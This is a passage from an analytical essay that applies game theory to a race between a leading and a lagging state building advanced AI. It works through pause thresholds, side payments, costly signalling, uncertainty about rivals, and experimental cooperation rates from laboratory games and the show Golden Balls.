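Let u be a state's chance of losing when both make the same move, which is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard, and let b = (1 − s)/σ, which is 1.5 here. A state will match a rival's pause if

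C > W(1 − e^(−b))u / (1 − s) − 1,

and will pause even against a rival who races if

C > sW(e^b − 1)u / (1 − s) − 1.

Applying both formulas to both states gives four thresholds.

| C must be above | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| To pause if the rival pauses | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| To pause even if the rival races | 1.4 | 16.4 |

At C = 1, when losing control is as bad as winning is good, both states race. At C = 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. At C = 4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard pauses too.

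Roussel and colleagues call these three outcomes preemption, subversion and safe harmony. Their fourth, trust, is a stag hunt, and by their formulas it can occur here only if the gap is below about 0.13. At a gap of 0.1, it occurs when C is between 2.8 and 4.3. The stag hunt that many writers see in the AI race may therefore exist only when the rivals are close. If one rival is clearly ahead, more trust between them would not change what either does.

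The game at C = 1 has the same structure as the one between the cautious and the confident side. The leader would match a pause, but the laggard races regardless, so the leader races as well. Letting the laggard move first would again lead both sides to pause, since the laggard would get 0.12 from a mutual pause and −0.05 from a mutual race. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games*, found a similar pattern in the laboratory. Unequal payoffs lowered cooperation when players moved at the same time, and when they took turns, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first.

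### Why the laggard is harder to persuade

At C = 2 the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

A leader has little need for the extra speed it gains by racing alone. Its chance of winning rises from 88 to 97 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe win falls to 83 per cent. It would rather pause alongside a pausing rival even if a catastrophe did no harm beyond the lost victory, which is why its threshold is below zero.

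If the leader is cautious, racing raises the laggard's chance of a safe win from 12 to 32 per cent. It also creates a chance of catastrophe of less than 6 per cent. The risk is this low because the leader still wins most of the time and does so safely, so the leader's caution makes racing more attractive to the laggard. Racing is worthwhile for the laggard unless a catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a win is good.

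*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In the model, they could do so without misjudging anything, because a laggard that pauses expects to lose anyway.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see losing control as costly, so a moratorium may be closer to their self-interest than people assume. They cite the open letters of 2023, American opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. Except for the international agreements, most of this evidence concerns the country that is probably ahead. In the worked case, the leader pauses once C passes 1.4, and whether both pause depends on the laggard's view of C, but American polls are very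 weak evidence of that view.

The model also leaves out politics within each state, such as a president who wants results before the next election. It assumes that both states know the gap and consider losing control equally bad. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that doubt about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain. In the model, doubt about the technology already has this effect, as it did for two equal states. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the laggard's threshold for matching a pause to about 1.6.

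### Sharing the gains

Persuading the laggard to fear catastrophe more is slow, and the leader may do better to make losing less bad. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, W falls from 1 to 0.7, and the laggard's threshold for matching a pause drops from about 3.6 to 2.2. At C = 3, that is enough for the laggard to join the leader's pause instead of racing alone. Closing half the gap between the two states would lower the threshold only to 2.8.

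W may be below 1 even if no one is generous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a winner could keep a decisive lead, but they consider the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. This could open a large gap in a short time. However, it would also make losing control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage.

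In the model, a lower W doesn't reduce the winner's payoff, because a safe win is still worth 1. That fits benefits that spread by themselves, such as new medicines, but power and money have to come out of the winner's share. Suppose the two states agree at C = 2 that whoever wins will hand over a fraction of the prize, and that a state caught racing forfeits the deal. The laggard prefers the deal to racing alone if the fraction is above about 12 per cent, and the leader prefers it to letting the laggard race if the fraction is below about 49 per cent. Any fraction in between leaves both better off.

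According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, if both parties hold enough of some resource they can pay each other with, several rival theories of bargaining give the same solution, which is to maximise the total gain and split it equally. Within that range, this means handing over about 30 per cent.

An equal split of the gain is different from an equal result, and people disagree about which is fair. The game that Flood and Dresher's colleagues played in 1950 had unequal payoffs. Roth (1993) records in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that a hundred rounds of mutual defection would have paid one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while a hundred rounds of cooperation would have paid them 50 cents and a dollar. Cooperation would have earned each player 50 cents more than defection, but their totals would still have been unequal. In the actual game, they earned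 40 and 65 cents.

*Fairness vs Goodness*, a post by Yudkowsky, retells the game from the players' notes. Armen Alchian, who had the lower payoffs, thought both players should finish with about the same total, so he defected now and then to catch up. John Williams thought this was stupid and punished it. Yudkowsky sided with Williams, but thought the best outcome for society would be a secret bribe to Alchian. A commenter worked out that a bribe of 25 cents would leave each player with 75 cents. But cooperation raised each player's earnings by the same 50 cents, so Williams owed nothing under the equal-gains rule.

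Leaders and laggards will probably disagree in the same way, with the leader measuring fairness from their current positions and the laggard measuring it from equality. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2006) also found in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that inequality significantly reduced cooperation over 40 rounds, because players with low payoffs were more likely to defect.

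### Paying a rival to pause

The agreement to share the prize is one kind of side payment, a transfer that depends on what the other player does. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* favours such contracts over ones that prescribe behaviour, which can be harder to write and enforce. In the first table of this section, the cautious side could offer the confident side 6 to pause. The cautious side would then end up with −6 instead of −18, and the confident side with 6 instead of −4.5. Any payment between 5 and 18 would work.

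When both players are tempted to defect, each must offer the other a payment for cooperating. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) give an example in which mutual cooperation is worth 10 to one player and 13 to the other, while defecting alone is worth 13 and 15. To remove the temptation, the better-off player must offer at least 3 and the other at least 2. If they offer exactly those amounts and both cooperate, they finish with 11 and 12, which narrows the gap between them from 3 to 1. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, let people make such offers in an experiment and found encouraging support for the idea, although the players' tastes for cooperation and equity complicated the results.

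Binding offers to pay for cooperation don't always produce it, even in theory. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1. If each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But one player can then replace that promise with an offer to pay slightly more than 1 for every act of cooperation, by either player. That player now does better by defecting, and the other's best response is to cooperate. The defector ends up with nearly 3 and the cooperator with almost nothing. Because this change is profitable, the original offers are not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the failure to players using contracts to change the game in their own favour.

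The race model is more favourable in this respect. At a 5 per cent risk on both sides, a government would have to pay its rival 9.5 to pause while it builds. That equals its whole gain from winning alone instead of racing, so it would be no better off. If each promises to pay the other 5 if it builds alone, neither can gain any longer by cheating, or by changing its offer.

A winner that controls everything could refuse to hand over the 5, so each government would have to deposit it beforehand with someone that government could never overpower. On this scale, 5 is half of what a safe win is worth, and no government has that much to deposit. A winner could also break a promise to share the prize, and the prize can't be handed over in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

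A leader could compensate the laggard with things that exist now, such as chips or access to its models, but these also narrow the gap, which can backfire. At C = 2 and a gap of 0.2, only the laggard races. Halving the gap lowers the laggard's threshold to 2.8, still too high for it to pause, and raises the leader's threshold for pausing against a racer from 1.4 to 4.3, so both would race. At C = 3, the same transfer would produce a stag hunt, where a mutual pause is possible if each trusts the other. Money, food or medicine would not narrow the gap, but they are worth little compared with a share in running the world.

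Joint control might be more believable than any promise of payment. If the two states built the decisive AI together and neither could operate it without the other, the laggard would not have to rely on the leader's gratitude, but it would need to be sure the leader had no second project.

### When an offer to pause looks like a trap

The model gives some support to Beijing's suspicion that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. A mutual pause leaves the leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning, and the laggard gives up its best opportunity to overtake. At C = 2, the laggard's pause raises the leader's payoff by 0.37. About 70 per cent of that gain comes from a better chance of winning and 30 per cent from a lower risk of catastrophe. So even a leader that sincerely fears losing control can benefit from the laggard's pause mainly because it is more likely to win.

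The laggard should therefore discount the leader's warnings, but it shouldn't conclude that the danger is invented, since a leader would welcome the laggard's pause whether or not the danger was real. The laggard can test the warnings by looking at what the leader will give up. A leader that only wanted to lock in its position would lose most of what it hoped to gain if it promised the laggard 30 per cent of the prize and the laggard could enforce the promise.

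A leader might instead threaten to race if the laggard does, which requires no sharing. At C = 2, a laggard that believed the threat would pause, since it would get 0.12 by pausing and −0.20 by racing. But if the laggard raced anyway, the leader would get 0.45 by racing and 0.51 by pausing, so carrying out the threat would hurt the leader. The laggard therefore has reason to doubt the threat unless the leader binds itself. A laggard that did give in would still have its 12 per cent chance, but it would resent having been threatened.

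Sometimes the laggard must compensate the leader for halting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a side that expects to win can be in deadlock when its rival is not. In the race model at a 5 per cent risk, a mutual race that the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning is worth 1.2 to the leader and −10.2 to the laggard. The leader would refuse a permanent halt on both sides unless the laggard offered it more than 1.2. A weaker state could offer trade concessions or territory in return for protection from a catastrophe that threatens the leader's people as much as its own.

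## Deciding when the rival's payoffs are unknown

In a stag hunt, a side that is willing to pause still has to guess whether its rival is willing too. It may know the rival's budget, speeches and past treaties without knowing how the rival ranks the outcomes. This uncertainty can prevent a pause that both sides would have kept.

Three things about a rival may be unknown: how it values winning against the harm of a catastrophe, how great it believes the danger is (its estimate of q), and how close it is to finishing, which it may be hiding.

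Different rivals may need different remedies. Suppose one rival has V = 10 and D = 90 and puts the risk at 5 per cent, while another has V = 60 and D = 90 and puts it at 20 per cent. Both would build against a side that was certain to pause, because their estimates are below their thresholds of 10 and 40 per cent. Good evidence of danger could raise the first rival's estimate above its threshold. The second rival's estimate would have to rise from 20 to more than 40 per cent, so it might be easier to change what that rival stands to gain.

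### How sure is sure enough

Let u be the chance that the rival pauses. If you pause, you give up (1 − q)V whatever the rival does, because building would have raised your payoff by that much in either case. In return you avoid a loss of qD, but only if the rival pauses too, since a rival who builds creates the risk anyway. Pausing is therefore better when u × qD is greater than (1 − q)V, or

u > (1 − q)V / (qD).

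With D = 9V, the figures are:

| Your estimate of q | How sure you must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

Below 10 per cent the formula gives a number above 100 per cent, which is another way of saying that the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would justify pausing. Above it, trust and danger can stand in for each other. (The formula treats u as the same whichever move you make. A leader who thinks that the rival's choice mirrors their own would need the earlier test for linked choices instead.)

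*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the hard part of a pause is verification and assurance. The threshold gives the amount of assurance needed, and it is easy to fall short of it. Suppose you put q at 15 per cent, think it 80 per cent likely that the rival would match a pause it was sure of, and think it 80 per cent likely that such a rival trusts you enough to go ahead. Although both odds are high, the chance that the rival pauses is only 64 per cent, barely above the 63 per cent needed.

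Uncertainty about q is simpler to handle, because the payoffs change in proportion to q. A side that thinks q is equally likely to be 5 or 25 per cent can use the average, 15 per cent, as long as the rival's choice is unrelated to which figure is right.

### How doubt spreads

The rival is making the same calculation, and its answer depends on what it expects you to do. Suppose that D = 9V for both sides and both know it, but each has a private estimate of q. Neither would revise its estimate on learning the other's. Each knows only that the other's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 per cent.

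Two thirds of these players have an estimate above 10 per cent, and anyone above that threshold would pause if they were sure their rival would too. Yet in the only equilibrium, everybody builds.

Players with estimates below 10 per cent build regardless, so the chance that a rival pauses is at most 67 per cent. At that chance, by the threshold formula, pausing makes sense only for players with estimates of at least 14.3 per cent, so everyone between 10 and 14.3 per cent builds as well. That lowers the chance of meeting a pauser to 52 per cent, which rules out more players, and so on. The table shows this process for this case and for one in which the estimates run evenly from 0 to 50 per cent.

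| Step | 0 to 30%: lowest estimate that could pause | Share left | 0 to 50%: lowest estimate that could pause | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 67% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 52% | 12.2% | 76% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 42% | 12.8% | 74% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 30% | 13.0% | 74% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 10% | 13.1% | 74% |
| 6 | 53.8% | none | 13.1% | 74% |

Algebra gives the same result. In any equilibrium with pausing, there is a cut-off x at which a player is indifferent, and everyone above x pauses. With estimates from 0 to 0.3, the chance that the rival is above x is (0.3 − x)/0.3. Setting this equal to the confidence that a player at x needs gives

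(1 − x)/(9x) = (0.3 − x)/0.3, or 9x² − 3x + 0.3 = 0.

This equation has no solution, because 3² − 4 × 9 × 0.3 is negative. Giving the two players different cut-offs doesn't help either, since the player with the lower one would always need more confidence in the other than the other's cut-off could justify.

With estimates from 0 to 0.5, the equation becomes 9x² − 5x + 0.5 = 0, whose solutions are 0.131 and 0.425. In the first equilibrium, players with estimates above about 13 per cent pause, which is 74 per cent of players. Two players drawn at random both pause 55 per cent of the time, and exactly one pauses 39 per cent of the time. In the second, only the 15 per cent of players with the highest estimates pause. Everyone building is an equilibrium here too, and a little extra optimism or pessimism would move players from the second equilibrium to one of the other two.

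The result is sensitive to the numbers, so a modest change in opinion can make a large difference to conduct or none at all. When a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, pausing becomes possible only once the top of the range reaches 36 per cent, at which point 44 per cent of players can pause. If a catastrophe is 12 times as bad and the top of the range stays at 30 per cent, everyone above 12.5 per cent could pause, which is 58 per cent of players.

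### A few hawks can be enough

A third of the players in the first example were committed builders, but Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a tiny fraction can have the same effect. In their game, two governments decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming, which may be political or psychological as well as financial, but not the other's. A government that stays unarmed against an armed rival suffers a large loss, and one that arms alone makes a small gain.

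Suppose the loss is 10, the gain is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Only governments with a cost below 0.1, or 1.25 per cent of the total, would arm against a rival they knew to be peaceful. But a government with a cost of 0.2 will now arm too, since arming also guards against a 1.25 per cent chance of losing 10. That raises the share of arming governments to 2.8 per cent, which leads those with slightly higher costs to arm as well. By the fifteenth step every government arms, although nearly all of them would have preferred that nobody did. Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 using a householder and a burglar who both carry guns, each worrying about what the other thinks he is thinking.

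Baliga and Sjöström also found that the spiral continues until every government arms if, at every cost level, the share of governments with lower costs, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least as large as that cost. The condition holds here. At a cost of 4, for example, half of all governments have lower costs, and half of the loss of 10 is 5. Now suppose that there are just as many hawks but that nearly all other governments have costs between 4 and 8. A government with a cost of 4 arms only if it sees at least a 39 per cent chance that the rival will, and the chance is now lower than that, so it does not arm. The spiral therefore depends less on the hawks than on whether enough governments have costs just above theirs.

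The race model behaves the same way. If estimates of q are spread evenly between 9.9 and 20 per cent, only one player in a hundred is a committed builder, yet nobody pauses. If the upper end is 25 per cent instead, there is an equilibrium in which 98 per cent of players pause.

### When talk helps

Every government in Baliga and Sjöström's game wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so one would expect all of them to claim to be peaceful and nobody to learn anything. They found an equilibrium in which talk does carry information, because some governments care more about avoiding surprises than about seeming harmless. Each government announces itself as a dove or a hawk before choosing. With the numbers above, their equations give three kinds of government:

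| Type | Share | Says | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 1.2) | 15% | Dove | Arms whatever it hears |
| Fairly tough (1.2 to 1.7) | 7% | Hawk | Arms unless the rival also says hawk |
| Normal (above 1.7) | 78% | Dove | Arms only if the rival says hawk |

Very tough governments claim to be doves so that they can catch the rival unarmed. Fairly tough governments would happily stay unarmed if the rival did too, but they hate being exploited. They say they are hawks so that they know what the rival will do. Because they don't mix with the governments claiming to be doves, fear can't spread through them from one nervous government to the next, and normal governments can risk trusting a rival that says it is a dove.

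Both sides always arm if they cannot talk. When they can, both stay unarmed in 62 per cent of meetings, and a very tough government arms against a trusting one in about 23 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as committed hawks become rarer. If the gain from arming alone were 0.006, so that fewer than one government in a thousand was a committed hawk, both sides would stay unarmed in 88 per cent of meetings. Talk does not help in a known prisoner's dilemma, because each side already knows that the other intends to arm.

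Their historical examples include both sincere and insincere doves. Before the First World War, Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany, which refused. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, without intending to keep it. A leader who calls for a slowdown in AI could be either kind, and a rival can't tell which from the call alone.

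### Proving it

If talk is not convincing enough, one government can try to prove its preferences. Baliga and Sjöström noted that the spiral cannot start if one government's preferences are common knowledge, and this holds in the race example too. Suppose that estimates run from 0 to 30 per cent, a range in which neither government would pause without proof, and that one government can prove that its own estimate is 15 per cent. If the rival expects this government to pause, it will pause as well whenever its own estimate is above 10 per cent, which is 67 per cent likely. The first government needs a likelihood of only 63 per cent, so it can pause. Only one government has to prove its estimate, and any estimate above 14.3 per cent would be enough.

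Few governments could prove with documents that they fear catastrophe, but they could signal it by doing something that a committed builder would not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such signals can reassure the other side if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The race model meets this condition, because a side that fears catastrophe expects to avoid a greater loss through a mutual pause and so has more reason to take risks to get one.

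Kydd later worked out how large the gamble should be in a two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out and tested in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A benign player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for defecting alone, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. A hostile player has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual cooperation. Trust, t, is the chance that the other player is benign. In a single round, a benign player would cooperate only if t were above one half.

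The players play twice, however, and the first round's payoffs are multiplied by a stake a. If benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, each side then knows which kind the other is. A hostile player could pretend to be benign by cooperating. On average it would lose a in the first round and gain 2t by exploiting a trusting partner in the second, so it doesn't pretend if a is at least 2t. A benign player is willing to risk cooperating in the first round if a is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). The first round's stakes must therefore be between 0.67 and 2 times those of the second when t is one third, and between 0.2 and 0.25 times when t is 10 per cent. Some stake will separate the two kinds of player however low the trust, but the range of stakes that works becomes very narrow as trust falls.

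In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, 321 people, mostly students, played this game for money. Under 60 per cent of cooperative signals came from benign players at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 per cent did at the highest. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. But at the lowest level of trust, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at those stakes. The laboratory was the easiest place for the theory to succeed, so governments that start with little trust should expect a good signal to fail to bring about cooperation fairly often.

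When rival AI builders are a few months apart, something like a delay of several weeks is closer to the right stake for reassurance. A statement of principles risks too little, because even a builder committed to racing would sign it, and closing every data centre without waiting for the rival risks more than a cautious builder would accept. The method also requires an earlier round, because a side that first thinks about reassurance when the decisive system is ready has nothing smaller left to risk.

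### When both sides are studying the same danger

So far we have treated each side's estimate of q as a fixed opinion, but q is a fact about the technology that both sides are trying to measure. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that don't know whether attacking has an advantage over defending. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if it does and a stag hunt if it doesn't. Each country gets a slightly inaccurate signal of which game they are in.

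In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, readings can be off by up to 1 and the game is a stag hunt whenever the true value is above 0. A country with a reading above 1 is sure that it is in a stag hunt. Above 2, it is also sure that its rival is sure. Above 3, it is sure that the rival is sure that it is sure. This chain of certainty always ends at some point, and Acharya and Ramsay proved that this is enough to make every country defect, however high its reading. Their proof applies when defecting is the safer choice against an unpredictable rival. They also found that talk often fails to help, a gloomier result than Baliga and Sjöström's. Yoder and Haynes point out that Acharya and Ramsay allow only talk, so the result doesn't count against costly signals.

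The payoffs in their stag hunt stay the same however high the reading is, whereas in the race model pausing becomes steadily more attractive as q rises. Baliga and Sjöström describe an earlier result, by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, that covers games like the race model. When both players see the true payoffs with a little noise, each picks the move that would be better against a rival equally likely to pause or race. With D = 9V, each side therefore pauses only if q is above about 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, a mutual pause is an equilibrium if the payoffs are common knowledge, but small doubts about what the other side has seen could destroy it.

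Shared evidence can also help. Suppose the side that thinks 5 and 25 per cent equally likely faces a rival that has better evidence and will pause only if the true figure is 25 per cent. The rival then pauses half the time, which is below the 63 per cent needed before, but a pause is worth most in those cases. Pausing gives up 0.85V and saves 0.5 × 0.25 × 9V, or about 1.1V, so it is now the better choice. Joint research on the danger can therefore be worth more than promises, provided each side believes the other's findings.

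### Not knowing who is ahead

How sure a side must be that its rival will pause also depends on how far along the rival is. At a 15 per cent risk, two equal rivals each need 63 per cent confidence that the other will pause. If one has a 90 per cent chance of winning a mutual race, it needs 75 per cent confidence, while the other needs only 25 per cent, since it would probably have lost anyway and risks little by pausing alone. The side that is behind can therefore pause with less confidence in its rival, if it knows it is behind.

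Knowing it can also make matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues modelled teams that cannot pause and can choose only how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own.

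They compared three conditions. Teams might know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

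Ignorance is safest because a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning, and reducing safety would risk a success it might have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability reduces safety if it is weak. At e = 1 its safety level is half its capability, so the danger arises when both teams are weak, since one of them still has to win.

When both capabilities are known, disaster is most likely when the teams are close in capability. The leader keeps just enough safety that the other team would not gain by cutting its own to overtake, and this level equals the gap between them divided by their enmity, e. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so full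 knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition. The exception is the third row of the table, where capability matters little and enmity is low.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the side with the higher score always wins. In its model, a lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, a side whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 higher wins about 95 per cent of the time.

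In their main simulation, with e at 0.9, the result reverses at a decisiveness of 6. Above 6, races are more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. Below 6, knowing each other's capabilities makes races safer, because a close rival gains little by cutting corners and a rival that can see it is far behind has less reason to try. Roussel and colleagues modelled a race between states using the same formula for who wins. Their two levels of technological uncertainty correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5, so moderate doubt about how to build superintelligence would be enough to move a race across that threshold.

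Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two dangers with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American intelligence could not check this, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the opposite danger, because the Americans learned from it that they were narrowly behind in space and began to sprint. The historical record fits the model, but the cases were chosen to illustrate it, and neither contest carried much risk that haste itself would destroy both sides.

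The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 it needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. Once the range had narrowed and success seemed to depend on effort, the United States stopped publishing, spent heavily and took more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that races grow more decisive as they near the end, so openness about capabilities does the most good early and the most harm late. They warn that hype can do the same damage as real progress by persuading states that a little extra effort will decide the race. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, every side spends less on safety because its rival gets part of the benefit.

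### Showing intentions without showing capabilities

Baliga, Sjöström and Kydd make a case for revealing more, while Armstrong and his colleagues found that ignorance was safest. The two results concern different choices. Baliga, Sjöström and Kydd study games in which players can stop and need to learn whether the other side would stop too. In the race Armstrong and his colleagues model, nobody can stop, so learning about a rival can only change how much risk each side takes. Their result applies when a race can't be paused, and it suggests that publishing benchmark results to calm a close rival could then backfire.

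Where a pause is possible, news of a rival's progress can help enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms could keep to a safe pace only if the others could see a cheat's progress soon enough to respond. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can also hinder the trust an agreement needs.

A side that wants a pause should therefore first reveal information about its willingness to stop, such as its estimates of the danger, the orders it has given and what it has already given up by delaying. It can then let inspectors report whether a forbidden training run is under way, but not how good its best model is. If one side is far ahead and the race has not reached its decisive stage, also showing capabilities may persuade the side that is behind to stop trying to catch up. If the two sides are close and near the end, it is safer to agree on the terms of the pause before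 either sees the other's results.

A large gap also gives the leader something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the two sides can keep such a pact without an outside enforcer depends on the size of the gap, so they have to know roughly how large it is.

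Inspectors can't keep the two kinds of information entirely apart. To confirm that a data centre is idle, they have to find out how big it is, and a rival that learns its size also learns how quickly the other side could start again.

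## Estimating what a rival will do from how people and AI models have played

In a stag hunt, whether to pause depends on u, the chance that the rival will pause too. A government that knows little about its rival could start from how often people cooperate with a stranger, then adjust for whatever it learns. Psychologists and economists have collected these cooperation rates since the 1950s, and studies published in 2026 add rates from idealised AI races with both people and language models as players.

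### One choice, small sums

Tanya's reasoning implies that nobody should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet many people do. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published experiments and found that assuming pure self-interest usually predicts the results badly. That assumption gets the effect of monetary stakes backwards and leaves out factors that changed people's choices, such as the content of the instructions.

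Hofstadter tried the game by letter in 1983. He asked twenty friends to choose a single move to play against each of the other nineteen, with the usual payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, and hoped they would see the case for superrationality. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that many people defect when they know the other player's move, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperate when they don't know it. The same participants cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know, according to *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, da Silva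 Castanheira and colleagues, 2019). If people thought through both possibilities, the last figure would lie between the other two. Several teams have since found the same pattern.

Shafir and Tversky suggest that people facing uncertainty often don't work through each possible case. Nobandegani and colleagues turned a similar idea into a model. Their simulated player imagines one result of cooperating and one result of defecting, then picks the move with the better result. In one of the original games, a player got 75 if both cooperated, 30 if both defected, 85 for defecting against a cooperator and 25 for cooperating against a defector. Of the four possible comparisons, only 75 against 30 favours cooperating, and it makes sense only if the other player's move changes along with one's own. A player who already knows the other's move can't make that comparison.

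A superrational player would produce the same pattern, since a rival's move that is already known can't be linked to a choice the player has yet to make. If people cooperate because they haven't thought the problem through, a government with a staff of analysts should cooperate less than they do, but if people are superrational, more analysis need not reduce cooperation. Nobandegani and colleagues cite evidence for the first, less hopeful explanation: people defect more when they deliberate, and those who score higher on an intelligence test cooperate less.

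In a prisoner's dilemma, only about 16 per cent of strangers cooperated when they knew the other player already had. This is the relevant figure for a side thinking of openly pausing first in the hope that its rival will follow.

### Large sums on television

In the final round of *Golden Balls*, a British game show, two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied the 574 finalists in 287 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. The average jackpot was about £13,400, or more than $20,000, and the largest was about £100,000.

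The finalists chose to split 53 per cent of the time, which van den Assem and colleagues describe as similar to earlier laboratory findings. Cooperation fell as the jackpot rose towards the median of £4,300, then levelled off at around 45 per cent. Contestants were also more willing to share a jackpot that looked small beside the amounts mentioned earlier in the show, even if they would have thought it large at home. This is called the "big peanuts" effect. Nobody competing for lasting control of the world would see the prize as small, so the 45 per cent rate is a better guide to a rival's behaviour than the 53 per cent average.

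Even that figure is probably too high for a race. A contestant facing a stealer won nothing either way, so splitting lost them no money and could make them look generous on television. Pausing while a rival builds is much worse than building too. The finalists had also talked face to face before choosing, which experiments have long shown raises cooperation more than written messages do.

A finalist's promise to split strongly predicted whether that person did. Yet contestants were not noticeably more likely to split with someone they had reason to expect would split. They were less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off the show, although they did not punish lies told earlier in the game. In a study of a similar Dutch programme, Belot and colleagues (2010) found that contestants who volunteered a promise to cooperate were more likely to do so, but promises the host had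 asked for did not predict cooperation. A promise that a leader makes in answer to an interviewer's question may be equally uninformative.

### Adjusting for the payoffs

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found in 1965 that cooperation rises with the ratio (R − P)/(T − S), which they called the cooperation index. In a prisoner's dilemma the index lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when mutual cooperation brings a large gain and defecting alone brings a modest one. It contains the same two differences that determined how closely two players' choices had to match. Several later experiments confirmed the relationship, according to Nobandegani and colleagues.

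| Game | Cooperation index | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky's example | 0.75 | 37% |
| *Golden Balls* | 0.50 | 53% |
| Hofstadter's letters | 0.40 | 30% |
| Race model, q = 9% | 0.45 | unknown |
| Race model, q = 5% | 0.24 | unknown |
| Race model, q = 1% | 0.05 | unknown |

The first three rows don't follow the index because the games differed in many other ways, including whether the players could talk. The index is more reliable within a single experiment, and it suggests that strangers would cooperate less often in a race at a 5 per cent risk than in any of the three games people played.

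### An AI race for two pounds

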